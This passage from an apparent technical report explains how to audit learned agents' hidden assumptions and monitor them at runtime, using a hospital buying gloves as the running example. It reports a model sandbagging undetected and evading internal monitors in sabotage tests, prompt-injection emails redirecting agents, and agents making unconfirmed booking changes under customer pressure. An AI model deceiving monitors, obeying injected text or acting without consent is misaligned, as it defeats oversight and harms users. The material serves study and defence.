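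The studies disagree about whether using different companies' models helps. Kohli found only slightly higher correlations within a model family than across families, and Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between frontier models from different companies as among Google's Gemini models. Both results fit the August experiment. But *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data, reports a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them.

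Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and also found that sharing a company had an effect. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. Sharing a company raised this kind of agreement by about 2 percentage points on one of the two leaderboards studied and about 7 on the other, differences that a smaller study could easily miss. *SynthAVE* varied prompts as well as models, so some of its same-family pairs may have been one model with two prompts. The evidence suggests that changing the model matters most and that changing the company may help a little more.

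Kim et al. and Hossain et al. both found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so the hospital faces a trade-off in choosing a reviewer. A frontier model that fails 10 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.56, would let 6 per cent of orders go out wrong. A small open-weight model that fails 34 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.07, would reduce that to about 4.4 per cent, but it would also reject about a third of the correct orders.

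### Testing the reviewer

The hospital needs the reviewer to catch enough of the mistakes that the buyer's agent makes, which doesn't require the two agents to be perfectly independent. A more useful assumption to write down is therefore "the reviewer misses at most 20 per cent of the buyer's agent's mistakes on our orders".

To check this, staff could run both agents on 1,000 past orders with known answers. If the buyer's agent gets 100 wrong, an independent reviewer with a 10 per cent failure rate would miss about ten of those errors, and a reviewer with the same blind spots might miss nearly all. Ten misses would support the assumption, because they would put the reviewer's true miss rate on such errors between about 5 and 18 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

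The test should use mistakes that the buyer's agent made itself. If staff plant the errors, the reviewer may catch them easily but still miss errors that come from a weakness it shares with the buyer's agent. People or fixed rules should decide which orders are wrong. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate less accurate models, because a judge accepts wrong answers it would have given itself.

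The hospital can run this test because it controls both agents. It can't do the same with the seller's agent, which might run on the same model as the buyer's without the hospital knowing.

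## Finding out what a learned agent assumes

The hospital may not know what to test, even in its own agent. Suppose nobody there knows that the buyer's agent learned in training to order elsewhere after two minutes without an acknowledgement. Staff could look for such a rule in several ways, which need different kinds of access to the agent, but any of them can miss it.

### Asking the agent

The easiest way to find out what an agent assumes is to ask it. In *Pitching the assumptions_made metadata field for AI Agents*, Thacker proposes that agents built on language models list their key assumptions in a standard field attached to each response. An agent told to book dinner at Malone's next Friday might list its guesses about which branch, what time and whether the children are coming. When one agent answers another, the receiving agent could correct a wrong guess before it causes trouble.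 For example, a seller's agent could add "assuming medium, as in your last order" to its quote for gloves.

Thacker suggests that readers try the idea but reports no test of whether the lists are accurate. The method should work best for gaps in a request, since the model can compare the request with the details it had to fill in. Habits from training are harder to detect this way, because the list is more text from the same model and need not match whatever determined the agent's actions. The hospital's agent might list that sellers are honest and have stock, but leave out the two-minute rule. A long and sensible list could also discourage staff from looking further.

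Staff can check the answer to a more specific question, provided they think to ask it. For example, they can ask what the agent will do when a seller has not replied after ten minutes, then compare its answer with what it does in a trial.

### Changing only the partner

In a partner-swap test, staff run the same purchase repeatedly and change one thing about the seller. They need a simulated seller they can adjust, but they don't need access to the internals of the buyer's agent. Suppose they vary the delay before the seller acknowledges the order, and the agent orders once when the delay is one minute and twice when it is 30. Halving that range seven times would locate the delay at which the agent starts ordering twice to within 14 seconds. If the agent's behaviour varies from run to run, staff have to repeat each step and compare how often it orders twice.

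This is the most direct evidence of a learned assumption, because only the delay changed and the behaviour changed with it. Swapping in a different company's agent would be less informative, because that agent might also word its messages differently or quote in another format, and staff would not know which difference mattered. A partner that adapts can hide the problem altogether, as some people did when they played *Overcooked* with self-play agents.

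The test can also miss rules that depend on a combination of conditions. If ten features of the seller can each take two values, there are 1,024 combinations, but changing one feature at a time from the usual seller covers only 11. A program can search for failures automatically. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) describes a search for changes in a controller's surroundings that make the controller violate its safety specification. In one example, a simulated car drives safely until the simulator's settings for turning and speed change. The engineer still chooses which settings the program may vary.

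### Cross-play tables

A cross-play table shows how well each agent of one kind performs with each agent of another. The table below uses invented figures for three buyer's agents, each trained with one of three sellers. It gives the share of orders that each buyer's agent places exactly once with each seller. Sellers 1 and 2 acknowledge an order within a minute, while seller 3 takes half an hour.

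| | Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Seller 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer trained with seller 1 | 98% | 97% | 8% |
| Buyer trained with seller 2 | 97% | 98% | 9% |
| Buyer trained with seller 3 | 96% | 97% | 98% |

The average is 98 per cent with training partners and 67 per cent with the others. This gap shows that some of the agents rely on their partners' habits, but the individual results are more useful because they show which ones. The third buyer works with every seller, so the failures come from the first two buyers, which must rely on something that sellers 1 and 2 share and seller 3 lacks. Staff would need a partner-swap test to identify that as speed, because the table does not.

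Without seller 3, the remaining scores would all be between 96 and 98 per cent and nothing would look wrong. How reassuring good scores are therefore depends on how varied the tested partners are. Companies may also be unwilling to lend their agents to a competitor's test, and testing every pairing of 20 buyers and 20 sellers means testing 400 pairs.

### Invariants from recorded runs

If the hospital can't run new tests, it may still have logs. Michael Ernst's program Daikon looks for invariants, conditions that were true every time a program reached a certain point. It starts with a set of templates, such as "x is never negative" or "x is at most y", fills them in with the recorded variables and discards any that the data contradict. *Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?* (2026) says that Daikon pioneered mining invariants from recorded runs, and that such methods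 typically depend on predefined templates or handcrafted conditions. They will miss any relationship that doesn't fit one of these.

From a log of 500 purchases, a tool of this kind might report:

- The total equals the price times the quantity.
- The acknowledgement arrives within 60 seconds of the acceptance.
- The order goes out on a weekday.

Any of these could be something the agent relies on, or just something that happened to be true. It's impossible to tell which from the log, because it contains no slow acknowledgements or weekend orders. Staff can still use the list to get ideas for partner-swap tests, since it would show them the delay even if they had never thought about it.

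Failed runs can help distinguish what an agent needs from what is merely usual. *Contract2Tool* (2026) learns which conditions must hold before an agent can use a software tool. It takes its evidence mainly from successful runs, but notes that failed ones may reveal missing preconditions. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) uses two to ten recorded runs to distinguish the states that every successful run must pass through from optional ones such as loading screens. With so few runs, an optional step that happened to occur each time would look essential.

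Other tools summarise an agent's behaviour as a diagram. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort an agent's actions and their results into broad categories. An algorithm then built a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move between them. The team tested this on an agent that checks computers for security flaws. In one scenario, a chain learned from 20 runs showed that when the agent found a weakness it could exploit, it exploited it immediately only 30 per cent of the time. Otherwise it ran more checks first. The team could see that this was inefficient, but not exactly why the agent did it. The categories can also hide an assumption. If the language model put every acknowledgement in one category regardless of delay, the two-minute rule would look like a random choice.

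Comparing summaries can help when a company replaces its agent. *Formalizing Lightweight Verification of Software Component Composition* (McCamant and Ernst, 2004) describes a technique that automatically generates descriptions of software components and uses them to report possible incompatibilities before an upgrade. If "acknowledges within 60 seconds" were true of the seller's old agent and false of its new one, the hospital would know what to test before the change took effect.

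### Probing internal representations

A probe is a small program trained to read information from the numbers inside a neural network as it runs. To test whether the buyer's agent represents how patient a seller is, researchers would record the agent's internal activity during many purchases, label each purchase "patient seller" or "impatient seller", and train the probe to predict the label from that activity. They would then test the probe on purchases it had not seen. This requires labelled examples and access to the network, so the hospital could do it with an agent it runs but not with the seller's.

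A successful probe shows that the information is present, not that the agent uses it. The agent might have picked up the seller's patience from how the seller worded its messages, then ignored it when choosing what to do. To check, researchers can alter the internal activity so that the probe's answer changes, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes too. If it does, the cause may still be something else that the alteration changed.

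An unsuccessful probe is harder to interpret. In training, every seller replied within a minute, so the agent gained nothing by representing how quickly sellers reply. It could have learned to order elsewhere after two minutes without representing any belief about sellers. A probe for such a belief would find nothing, even though the agent depends completely on quick replies. Probes therefore work better for beliefs that vary from partner to partner than for assumptions that were true of every partner in training.

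### Reading written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. If the buyer's agent writes "no reply after two minutes, so this seller is probably unavailable", staff can read the assumption directly. But the text may leave out something that influenced the decision. Staff can check by also running a partner-swap test. If the agent orders twice only when the acknowledgement is slow, but its reasoning mentions only the price, the reasoning has left out a cause of the second order.

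In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-authored a paper that called chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to watch agents, as Gizmodo reported. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's monitorability, meaning how useful its reasoning is for detecting misbehaviour, had fallen compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In adversarial tests, it could deliberately underperform without being noticed, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it across most lengths of output.

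These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, and found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. The results show that an auditor can't treat a clean chain of thought as proof that nothing is wrong, but they don't show that Astra conceals its reasons in ordinary work. OpenAI also concluded that auditing needs techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

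With an ordinary learned assumption, the more likely problem is that the agent never writes it down. If an agent never questions whether sellers reply quickly, it has no need to state that they do. Future models may also write down less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's use of looped Transformers, which let a model do more of its processing internally, alarmed several safety experts. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could not read the reasoning steps at all.

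### Computing the weakest assumption

All these methods start with an agent and look for what it relies on. If someone has an exact model of the agent, a program can compute what it relies on instead. *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, 2002) presents a way to do this, developed in work on autonomous software at NASA. The method takes a model of one component and a property that must hold, and computes the weakest assumption, which is the least that one must require of everything else for the property to hold.

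Suppose a seller's agent ships 200 boxes every time it receives an order message, and finishes shipping before it reads the next one. The property to check is that no order ships twice. For one order number, the agent and the property together have five states.

| State | Messages received | Shipments | Next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | An order message leads to state 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Shipping leads to state 2 |
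| 2 | 1 | 1 | An order message leads to state 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shipping leads to the error state |
| Error | 2 | 2 | None |

The buyer controls the order messages but not the shipping. The computation has three steps:

1. **Combine the agent with the property and hide its internal actions.** This gives the table above, with shipping marked as something the buyer can neither see nor prevent.
2. **Move the error backwards.** In state 3 the agent will ship again whatever the buyer does, so state 3 counts as an error too. State 2 does not, because the buyer can still avoid the error by sending nothing.
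3. **Extract the assumption.** The agent goes from state 1 to state 2 without the buyer seeing it, so the program merges the two. If any state in a merged group were an error, the whole group would count as one, because the buyer could not be sure of avoiding it. Three states remain: no message sent, one message sent, and error. Deleting the error state leaves a rule that allows one message and no more.

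The weakest assumption is therefore that the buyer sends at most one message per order number. Giannakopoulou and colleagues prove that this kind of result is exact. If E is any possible environment, M the component, P the property and A the computed assumption, then:

E satisfies A if and only if E and M together satisfy P

The "only if" direction means that the property holds in every environment that satisfies A. The "if" direction means that A excludes no environment in which the property would hold. A rule that the buyer may order only on Mondays and only once per number would also prevent double shipments, but it would exclude good buyers. The "if" direction also means that any buyer that might break A could cause a double shipment. For example, a buyer's agent that receives no acknowledgement may sensibly resend its order with the same number, assuming that a duplicate does no harm,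 but with this seller the hospital would get 400 boxes.

The program can also report that the property holds in every environment, as it would if the agent kept a permanent list of the orders it had shipped. If the agent sometimes shipped twice with no order, the program would report that no environment can prevent a violation. If the agent shipped twice for each message, the program would return the assumption that the buyer never orders anything. Giannakopoulou and colleagues treat assumptions that leave no useful behaviour as a sign that the component is faulty.

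The method was applied to the control software of an experimental Mars rover. One component, a condition checker, shared a variable with the main program. The property was that after the main program read the variable, the checker should not read it until the main program had cleared it. The tool produced a seven-state assumption from a model with 524 states. The assumption required the main program to take a lock before reading the variable and hold it until the variable was clear. A developer had suspected that the code could break the property but had never found a run in which it did.

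### Learning the assumption from queries

The 2002 method gives no result if it runs out of memory partway through. In *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification*, Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003) build up the assumption gradually, using Dana Angluin's L* algorithm. L* learns an unknown set of sequences through two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a particular sequence belongs to the set. A conjecture checks whether a complete state machine is right and returns a counterexample if it is wrong. A model checker, a program that explores every possible run of a model, answers both kinds of query.

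For the seller's agent, the process goes as follows:

1. L* asks whether it is safe for the buyer to send nothing, and then whether it is safe to send one order message. Both answers are yes.
2. It has found no difference between the two situations, so it conjectures a machine with one state, in which the buyer may send any number of messages.
3. The model checker finds a counterexample: order, ship, order, ship.
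4. L* now also asks, for each situation, whether one more message would be safe.

| Messages sent so far | Safe now? | Safe after one more? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| One | Yes | No |
| Two | No | No |

The three rows differ, so the new conjecture has three states. It allows one message but not two. The model checker confirms that the seller's agent never ships twice whenever the buyer obeys this rule.

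It then checks whether the actual buyer's agent satisfies the assumption. If that agent never resends an order, the proof is complete. If it does resend, the model checker returns the sequence "order, order" and replays it against the seller's agent. The goods ship twice, so the fault is real. If the replay had done no harm, the assumption would have been stricter than necessary, and L* would have loosened it and tried again. If the final machine has n states, including the error state, L* makes at most n − 1 wrong conjectures.

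On the rover software, the method found a violation on the fourth conjecture. It explored at most 464 states at once, compared with 3,630 for a direct check of both components, but it took 8.6 seconds instead of 0.5. The 2002 paper had reported that the design met the assumption for a property with almost the same wording. The later paper doesn't explain the difference, which may come from a change in the models.

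Both methods cover only safety properties, so they can't establish what must be true for the gloves to arrive eventually. They also need a model of the component. In principle, L* could run its membership queries directly on a learned agent, for example by sending it two order messages in a test warehouse and counting the shipments. But *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* argues that this is impractical for deployed agents, which nobody can query thousands of times through live systems. Each query would also need several trials if the agent responds differently from run to run.

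Confirming a conjecture is even harder. When the partner is unknown, Cobleigh and colleagues suggest replacing the second check with a set of test sequences guaranteed to expose any error. That guarantee requires an upper limit on the number of states the tested system can have, and nobody knows a useful limit for a large neural network.

### Systems that contain a neural network

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) avoids modelling the learned part. Its example is an aeroplane that steers itself along a taxiway. A 24-layer neural network estimates the plane's heading and its distance from the centre line using a camera image, and an ordinary controller uses these estimates to steer. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

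They model the controller and the plane's movement, let the network's estimates take any value, and compute the weakest assumption on those estimates. This assumption is looser than requiring the estimates to be correct. With position and heading divided into three ranges each, there are nine possible estimates. If the plane is to the right of the line and pointing further right, three of the nine are acceptable. One is correct, one gets the position wrong and one gets the heading wrong, but all three make the controller turn left.

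The assumptions were small enough to use. In a version based only on the network's estimates, the program found a seven-state assumption in under a tenth of a second when there were nine possible outputs. With 303 possible outputs, the model of the controller and plane had 92,709 states, and the program took 82 seconds to find a 301-state assumption.

Which assumption is weakest depends on which observations it can refer to. An assumption that refers to the plane's true position as well as the estimates can be less strict. But the plane uses the network because it doesn't know its true position. An assumption about the estimates alone has to be stricter, and for some systems no such assumption will be enough. The team considers it infeasible to prove that the network meets the assumption, so they propose checking its outputs during operation. For two versions of the network, the estimated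 probability of breaking the assumption at some point approached 1 as the run got longer, though more slowly for the more accurate version.

The hospital could use the same approach for its partners' learned agents. Suppose its payment program follows written rules and pays whenever it receives a delivery report. The weakest assumption that ensures no order is paid for twice is that the carrier's agent sends at most one report per order number. The hospital can compute this assumption without access to the carrier's agent, but the computation doesn't show what that agent needs from the hospital.

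Later work on perception uses probabilities instead of requiring certainty. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) runs the perception network on a separate set of data for each environmental condition, such as bright or dark lighting, and builds a statistical model of its errors in each. The method doesn't require access to the network's internals, but an expert has to list the conditions, so it can miss one that the expert did not consider.

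### Can an audit show that the list is complete?

A sceptic could argue that no audit of a learned agent can ever be complete:

1. An audit checks assumptions that somebody has stated.
2. A learned agent contains no statements of its assumptions. It has only dispositions, tendencies to respond in certain ways to certain situations.
3. Auditors can discover dispositions only by testing, and they can test only finitely many partners.
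4. Any finite set of results is consistent with some further disposition that the tests did not trigger.
5. So no audit can show that the list of assumptions is complete.

The second step is true but matters less than it seems. Software written entirely by people can also have unstated assumptions, as HBase did when it depended on a stream's undocumented behaviour. An assumption doesn't have to be written down inside the agent, either. The seller's agent that ships on every message contains no rule about duplicates, yet a program can compute its weakest assumption, and the list is provably complete for that agent and that property.

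The learned case differs because there is no exact model, which makes the third and fourth steps hard to avoid. Suppose a seller's agent ignores a duplicate order if the original was among the last 1,000 it received, and otherwise ships again. Auditors who resend each order within a day might never see a double shipment. Random sampling helps somewhat. If 299 partners drawn at random from a population cause no failure, auditors can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of that population would cause one. This does not cover kinds of partner absent from the population, or rare failures with partners that passed.

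Auditors could extend their results to similar partners if they knew that small changes in a partner cause only small changes in the agent's behaviour. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) proves results of this type for one kind of safety, under stated mathematical conditions. The hospital would have to show that its agent meets such conditions. It cannot assume this, because under the two-minute rule, a reply after 121 seconds instead of 119 leads to two orders instead of one.

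One reply to the sceptic is that the hospital can write a contract from outside and check the agent against it, so nobody needs the agent's own list. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) does something similar for programs that call language models. It derives the contract expected at each call without looking at the code, so that missing checks can be measured. A contract for the buyer's agent might require exactly one order for each purchase, assuming the seller acknowledges within an hour. If the seller takes 30 minutes and the agent orders twice, the agent has broken the contract's guarantee even though the assumption held. Anyone with the messages can see this without knowing about the two-minute rule.

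This reply works for judging what has already happened. It also makes the agent's owner responsible for any hidden assumption that the contract does not allow. But it does not answer the sceptic about future behaviour. Auditors would have to show that the agent will keep the contract with every seller that replies within an hour, and they can still run only finitely many tests.

For some properties, the owner can avoid the problem by not relying on the learned agent. A seller could put a short, ordinary program between its agent and the warehouse to record the number of every order shipped and refuse to ship that order again. If every shipment has to pass through this program, and its record is reliable, then no order ships twice, whatever the agent has learned and whatever the buyer sends. Auditors can verify this without testing the agent. But the program can only block actions, so it can't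 make the agent ship an order that it has wrongly ignored. The auditors' evidence that orders get shipped still comes from the cases they have tried.

The contract can also be incomplete. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a program that checks agents' recorded runs against rules stated directly in their instructions. It leaves out inferred or assumed rules so it doesn't add obligations that nobody stated, but it would pass an agent that bought the wrong size of gloves if nobody had specified a size. The hospital can at least find this kind of gap by asking its staff what they need, and then add the size to the contract.

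## Checking assumptions while the system runs

Tests before deployment can cover only some of the sellers the buyer's agent will deal with. The hospital can also use runtime verification, in which a monitor reads the agent's messages and actions during each purchase and reports when a stated condition is met or broken. This provides little evidence about future purchases, but it may catch a problem early enough to prevent harm.

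### From a condition to a verdict

A monitor starts from a formula. Linear temporal logic extends "and", "or" and "not" with operators for the order of events, including G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"). The hospital might write two conditions for each order:

- The buyer's agent never pays before a delivery report arrives: (not pay U report) or G(not pay)
- Every question to the seller gets a reply: G(question → F reply)

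The first formula is true if the agent does not pay until a report arrives, or never pays. A program can turn the formula into an automaton, a state machine that reads one event at a time.

| Current state | If a report arrives | If the agent pays | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report yet | Move to "reported" | Move to "broken" | Still open |
| Reported | Stay | Stay | Met for good |
| Broken | Stay | Stay | Broken for good |

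A monitor's verdict is final once no later event could change it. For example, if an agent pays too early, no later event can undo the breach, so the monitor can report it immediately. If the monitor receives the payment request before the bank does, it can also block the payment.

The automaton for the second condition has only two states, "reply owed" and "nothing owed". A question moves it to the first and a reply moves it to the second, so the verdict can keep changing while the system runs. After three days of silence the monitor still can't report a breach, because the reply may come on the fourth day. Since this is a liveness condition and not a safety condition, the monitor can give a final verdict only when the run ends.

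Adding a deadline lets a monitor detect violations of the second condition. If the seller must reply within 30 minutes, the automaton gains a "broken" state, which it enters when that time passes without the required reply. The monitor then needs a timer, because a missing reply is not an event and would not trigger an update to its verdict.

### How ContrAgent checks a contract

ContrAgent, which Xiao and colleagues presented in September 2026, applies this method to contracts in five steps:

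1. A person writes the contract's formulas, or a language model drafts them from a policy document. A program links each formula to a fixed set of tests, such as whether the agent called a certain tool or how many times. The system then translates the formula back into English for a person to review.
2. ContrAgent prepares two monitors for each contract. One follows the assumption, which concerns tool results, user input, permissions and other agents' actions. The other follows the guarantee.
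3. When the agent proposes an action, both monitors process it before it runs.
4. The contract is "idle" if its assumption is broken for good. It is "failed" if its guarantee is broken for good and its assumption is not. Otherwise it is "active".
5. If the action would break the guarantee, ContrAgent blocks it, redirects the agent to a safer action or refers the decision to a person. It also sends the model a short explanation.

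The separate "idle" verdict prevents the hospital's agent from being blamed for a failure by the carrier's agent. Without it, the hospital's staff might spend a day looking for a fault in their own agent.

Suppose the contract for the buyer's agent assumes that at most one delivery report arrives per order. The agent guarantees that it will not pay before a report arrives, and that it will make a payment after each report and before the run ends. The table shows the events for order 17.

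| Event | Assumption | Guarantee | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent places the order. | True so far | True so far | Active |
| It checks its messages and finds a request for early payment. | True so far | True so far | Active |
| It tries to pay. | True so far | Would be broken for good | Failed, so ContrAgent blocks the payment |
| It checks again and finds a delivery report. | True so far | Payment owed | Active |
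| It pays. | True so far | True so far | Active |
| It checks again and finds a second report for order 17. | Broken for good | Second payment owed | Idle |

ContrAgent removes the blocked payment from the trace so the agent can continue. In the last row, the guarantee alone would require the hospital to pay twice, but because the assumption has failed, the contract requires nothing more of the agent. ContrAgent can also withhold the second report from the agent, although withholding a tool's result can't undo what the tool did to produce it.

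If the run had ended before the agent paid, the contract would have failed. ContrAgent reminds the agent of any unmet obligation before the run ends.

### Results on four benchmarks

The first benchmark, SOPBench, tests whether customer-service agents follow written procedures. Xiao and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks in each of seven fields, such as banking and healthcare, with four kinds of safeguard.

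| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure included in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model checks each action | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45 per cent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 per cent. But the share of permitted tasks completed under ContrAgent fell to 68 per cent.

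The other three tests used recorded runs:

- **AgentDojo** contains attacks hidden in emails and other text that an agent reads. ContrAgent reduced the share that succeeded from 18.0 to 5.3 per cent across 22 models. Of the attacks it missed, 82 per cent involved no harmful tool call, so it had nothing to block. Another set of contracts lowered the rate to 1.7 per cent, but the team had derived them from the same attacks.
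- **R-Judge** contains 571 records of safe and unsafe behaviour. ContrAgent scored 91.8 per cent on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms, compared with 74.4 for GPT-4o and about 89 for people. A system with a language model as judge did better.
- **τ²-bench** contains customer-service conversations. Claude 3.7 succeeded in all four attempts on 25 to 60 per cent of tasks, depending on the field, but on none of them did it also follow every rule each time.

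The last result is less bad than it sounds, because nearly all of Claude's successful runs broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks completed properly in all four attempts rose from zero to 59, 26 and 19 per cent in the three fields.

A monitor also misses whatever its contracts leave out. ContrAgent caught about 75 per cent of 5,435 unsafe runs recorded on SOPBench. Correcting how ContrAgent read the most important event raised this share by only 0.3 percentage points, so the team attributes the remaining misses to gaps in the contracts.

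The models in these tests are now old, but the monitor's verdicts don't depend on the model. A bigger reservation is that ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three authors work. People also reviewed the contracts before the tests, so the results don't show how well ContrAgent would work with contracts that a language model wrote alone.

### Offering only the permitted tools

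ContrAgent checks an action after an agent proposes it. Concordat, a Python library (Sikaroudi, 2026), intervenes one step earlier by offering a language model only the tools it may use at the current stage of the task. The buyer's agent, for example, would not see a payment tool until a delivery report had arrived.

The developer marks each tool with the stage at which the agent may use it and the stage it leads to. Concordat rejects the design if any stage has no route to a permitted ending. Concordat can also reserve a decision for a person, so that the model can only request it. In the first live run, a model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on the list of available tools. Sikaroudi then added a note explaining that the list changes from step to step.

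The test used 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change to a booking. Sikaroudi told the simulated customers to push back the first time the agent asked, with phrases like "just do it and stop asking", and to say yes only if the agent asked again.

| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Tasks passed |
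|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| GPT-4.1 | Standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

Concordat was certain to score zero on unconfirmed changes because it offered the tools that make changes only when the customer's latest message contained a clear yes, and the test used the same definition of confirmation. The standard agent's failures are more informative. Sikaroudi read the messages before 49 flagged changes and found only two that might count as consent. With cooperative customers, the standard agent running on Haiku made every change after an explicit yes, so testing it only with them would have revealed no unconfirmed changes.

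τ-bench's own scoring missed most of the problem. In the first Haiku run, the standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks and still received full marks in eight of them, because the bookings ended up as the customer wanted. An auditor who looks only at outcomes would likewise pass a buyer's agent that pays before delivery, provided the gloves arrive.

The difference in tasks passed was not statistically significant for either model. But with Haiku, 13 task-runs succeeded only with the standard agent, and in 11 of these the Concordat agent gave up and transferred the customer to a person. Sikaroudi then instructed the agent to explain that it needed a yes and ask again. The GPT-4.1 runs included this instruction, so the two models' results aren't directly comparable.

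The keyword test is also crude because it would accept "yes, but not that one". Sikaroudi recommends a confirmation button for real use. For the glove purchase, a structured delivery report with an order number would serve the same purpose.

### When no one sees every event

ContrAgent and Concordat each follow one agent's session. In the glove purchase, no single company sees every message, and a message that one agent has already sent may not have reached the agent making a decision.

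*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example from software development. One agent tests a change to a program and another decides whether to merge it. The tests pass, and the result reaches the second agent. A later test fails, but the second agent merges the change before that result arrives. A monitor that could read a combined log would block the merge. The second agent has no such log, so it can only act on the latest result it has received.

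Causal Past Logic is a language for writing conditions of this kind into the choices and loops of ZipperGen's workflows. A condition can refer to the latest state of another agent that the deciding agent could know about, and to the other agent's history up to that state. In the example, merging requires that the tests have passed, that no later failure is visible, and that the result is for the version now up for merging. A security check must meet similar conditions.

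To evaluate such a condition, each agent counts how many of every other agent's events it knows about. It attaches these counts to its messages, along with the other agents' latest known states. Suppose the carrier's agent, at its fourth event, sends the buyer's agent a message that the van is on time. At its sixth event, it tells the seller's agent that the van has broken down. The seller's agent then sends the buyer's agent an invoice with the news of the breakdown and a count of six for the carrier attached. If the carrier's message arrives after the invoice, with a count of four, the buyer's agent keeps the report of the breakdown because its count is higher.

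Bollig proved that each agent always computes the correct answer for the events it could know about, and checked the proof in Lean. The overhead is modest for small groups. In the software example, with four agents, the monitor took less than 0.1 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. For a larger test condition, going from two to 32 agents raised the added data from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes.

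Writing the conditions takes some care. Bollig had GPT-6 Astra generate workflows that needed such conditions, and all six final versions worked. But in one run, the model first applied a condition meant for another agent's history to the deciding agent's own, and the error showed up only in the model's own tests.

The proof assumes that every agent runs the monitor as designed. In the glove purchase, the seller's agent would have to pass on the carrier's status accurately, even when the seller would prefer that the hospital not know about a breakdown. The carrier would also have to accept that its status reaches companies it never contacted.

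### Tracing a failure to an agent

When ContrAgent reports a problem, it identifies the contract, the action and whether the assumption or the guarantee failed. An auditor can use several such reports to find the agent responsible for a failed purchase. If the seller's assumption failed, the auditor looks for the contract whose guarantee should have covered it, and repeats this step until they find a guarantee that failed even though its assumption held. The search may also end at a condition that no contract guaranteed, such as the road being open.

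This can go wrong when two agents rely on each other. Suppose the carrier's agent guarantees to collect the boxes on Wednesday, assuming they are packed when the van arrives. The seller's agent guarantees to pack them by noon, assuming the carrier collects them that day.

| What happened | Carrier's contract | Seller's contract |
|---|---|---|
| The boxes were packed, but no van came. | Failed | Idle |
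| The van came at two, but the boxes were not packed. | Idle | Failed at noon, then idle |

In the first case, the reports correctly attribute the failure to the carrier. In the second, the seller's contract fails at noon, because the boxes aren't packed and the carrier could still collect. The van then leaves empty, so by the end of Wednesday the seller's assumption has failed too, and under ContrAgent's definitions the verdict changes from "failed" to "idle". The final reports attribute the failure to neither agent, even though the seller's own mistake caused its assumption to fail.

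Xiao and colleagues warn that if an assumption depends on later events, blame remains provisional until the trace is complete. Here the complete trace gives the misleading answer, so the auditor also needs to know when each verdict changed. The companies could avoid the problem by having the seller assume only that a van comes, because the seller can't prevent that by failing to pack.

Nobody has shown how reliably such reports would identify the right agent. All four of ContrAgent's benchmarks test one agent with its tools and users, and Xiao and colleagues leave contracts that span several agents to future work. A breach that the method finds may also not have caused the failure. A van that arrives ten minutes late breaks its guarantee, but if the hospital's loading bay was closed all day, the gloves would have been late anyway. The reports also depend on accurate and complete traces, and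 each company records its own.

### What a proof still assumes

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (October 2026) offers a stronger guarantee than a monitor that looks for known violations. Its gatekeeper, the Airlock, runs an action only if the agent proves that the action satisfies the contract in every case that a model of the tool allows.

In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels that an agreed language model rates at least 7 out of 10. It first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission, but the model rates the hotel 5. Asking again returns the same recorded rating, so no valid proof exists for the booking. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to another address. The Airlock blocks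 both actions without needing to detect the commission or recognise the email as an attack.

The guarantee depends on seven assumptions. The table gives an example of how each could fail if the hospital used an Airlock to keep its agent within a £2,000 budget.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs. | A bug lets through a false proof that a payment fits the budget. |
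| The models cover everything the tools can do. | The model allows for one payment per call, but a retry makes two. |
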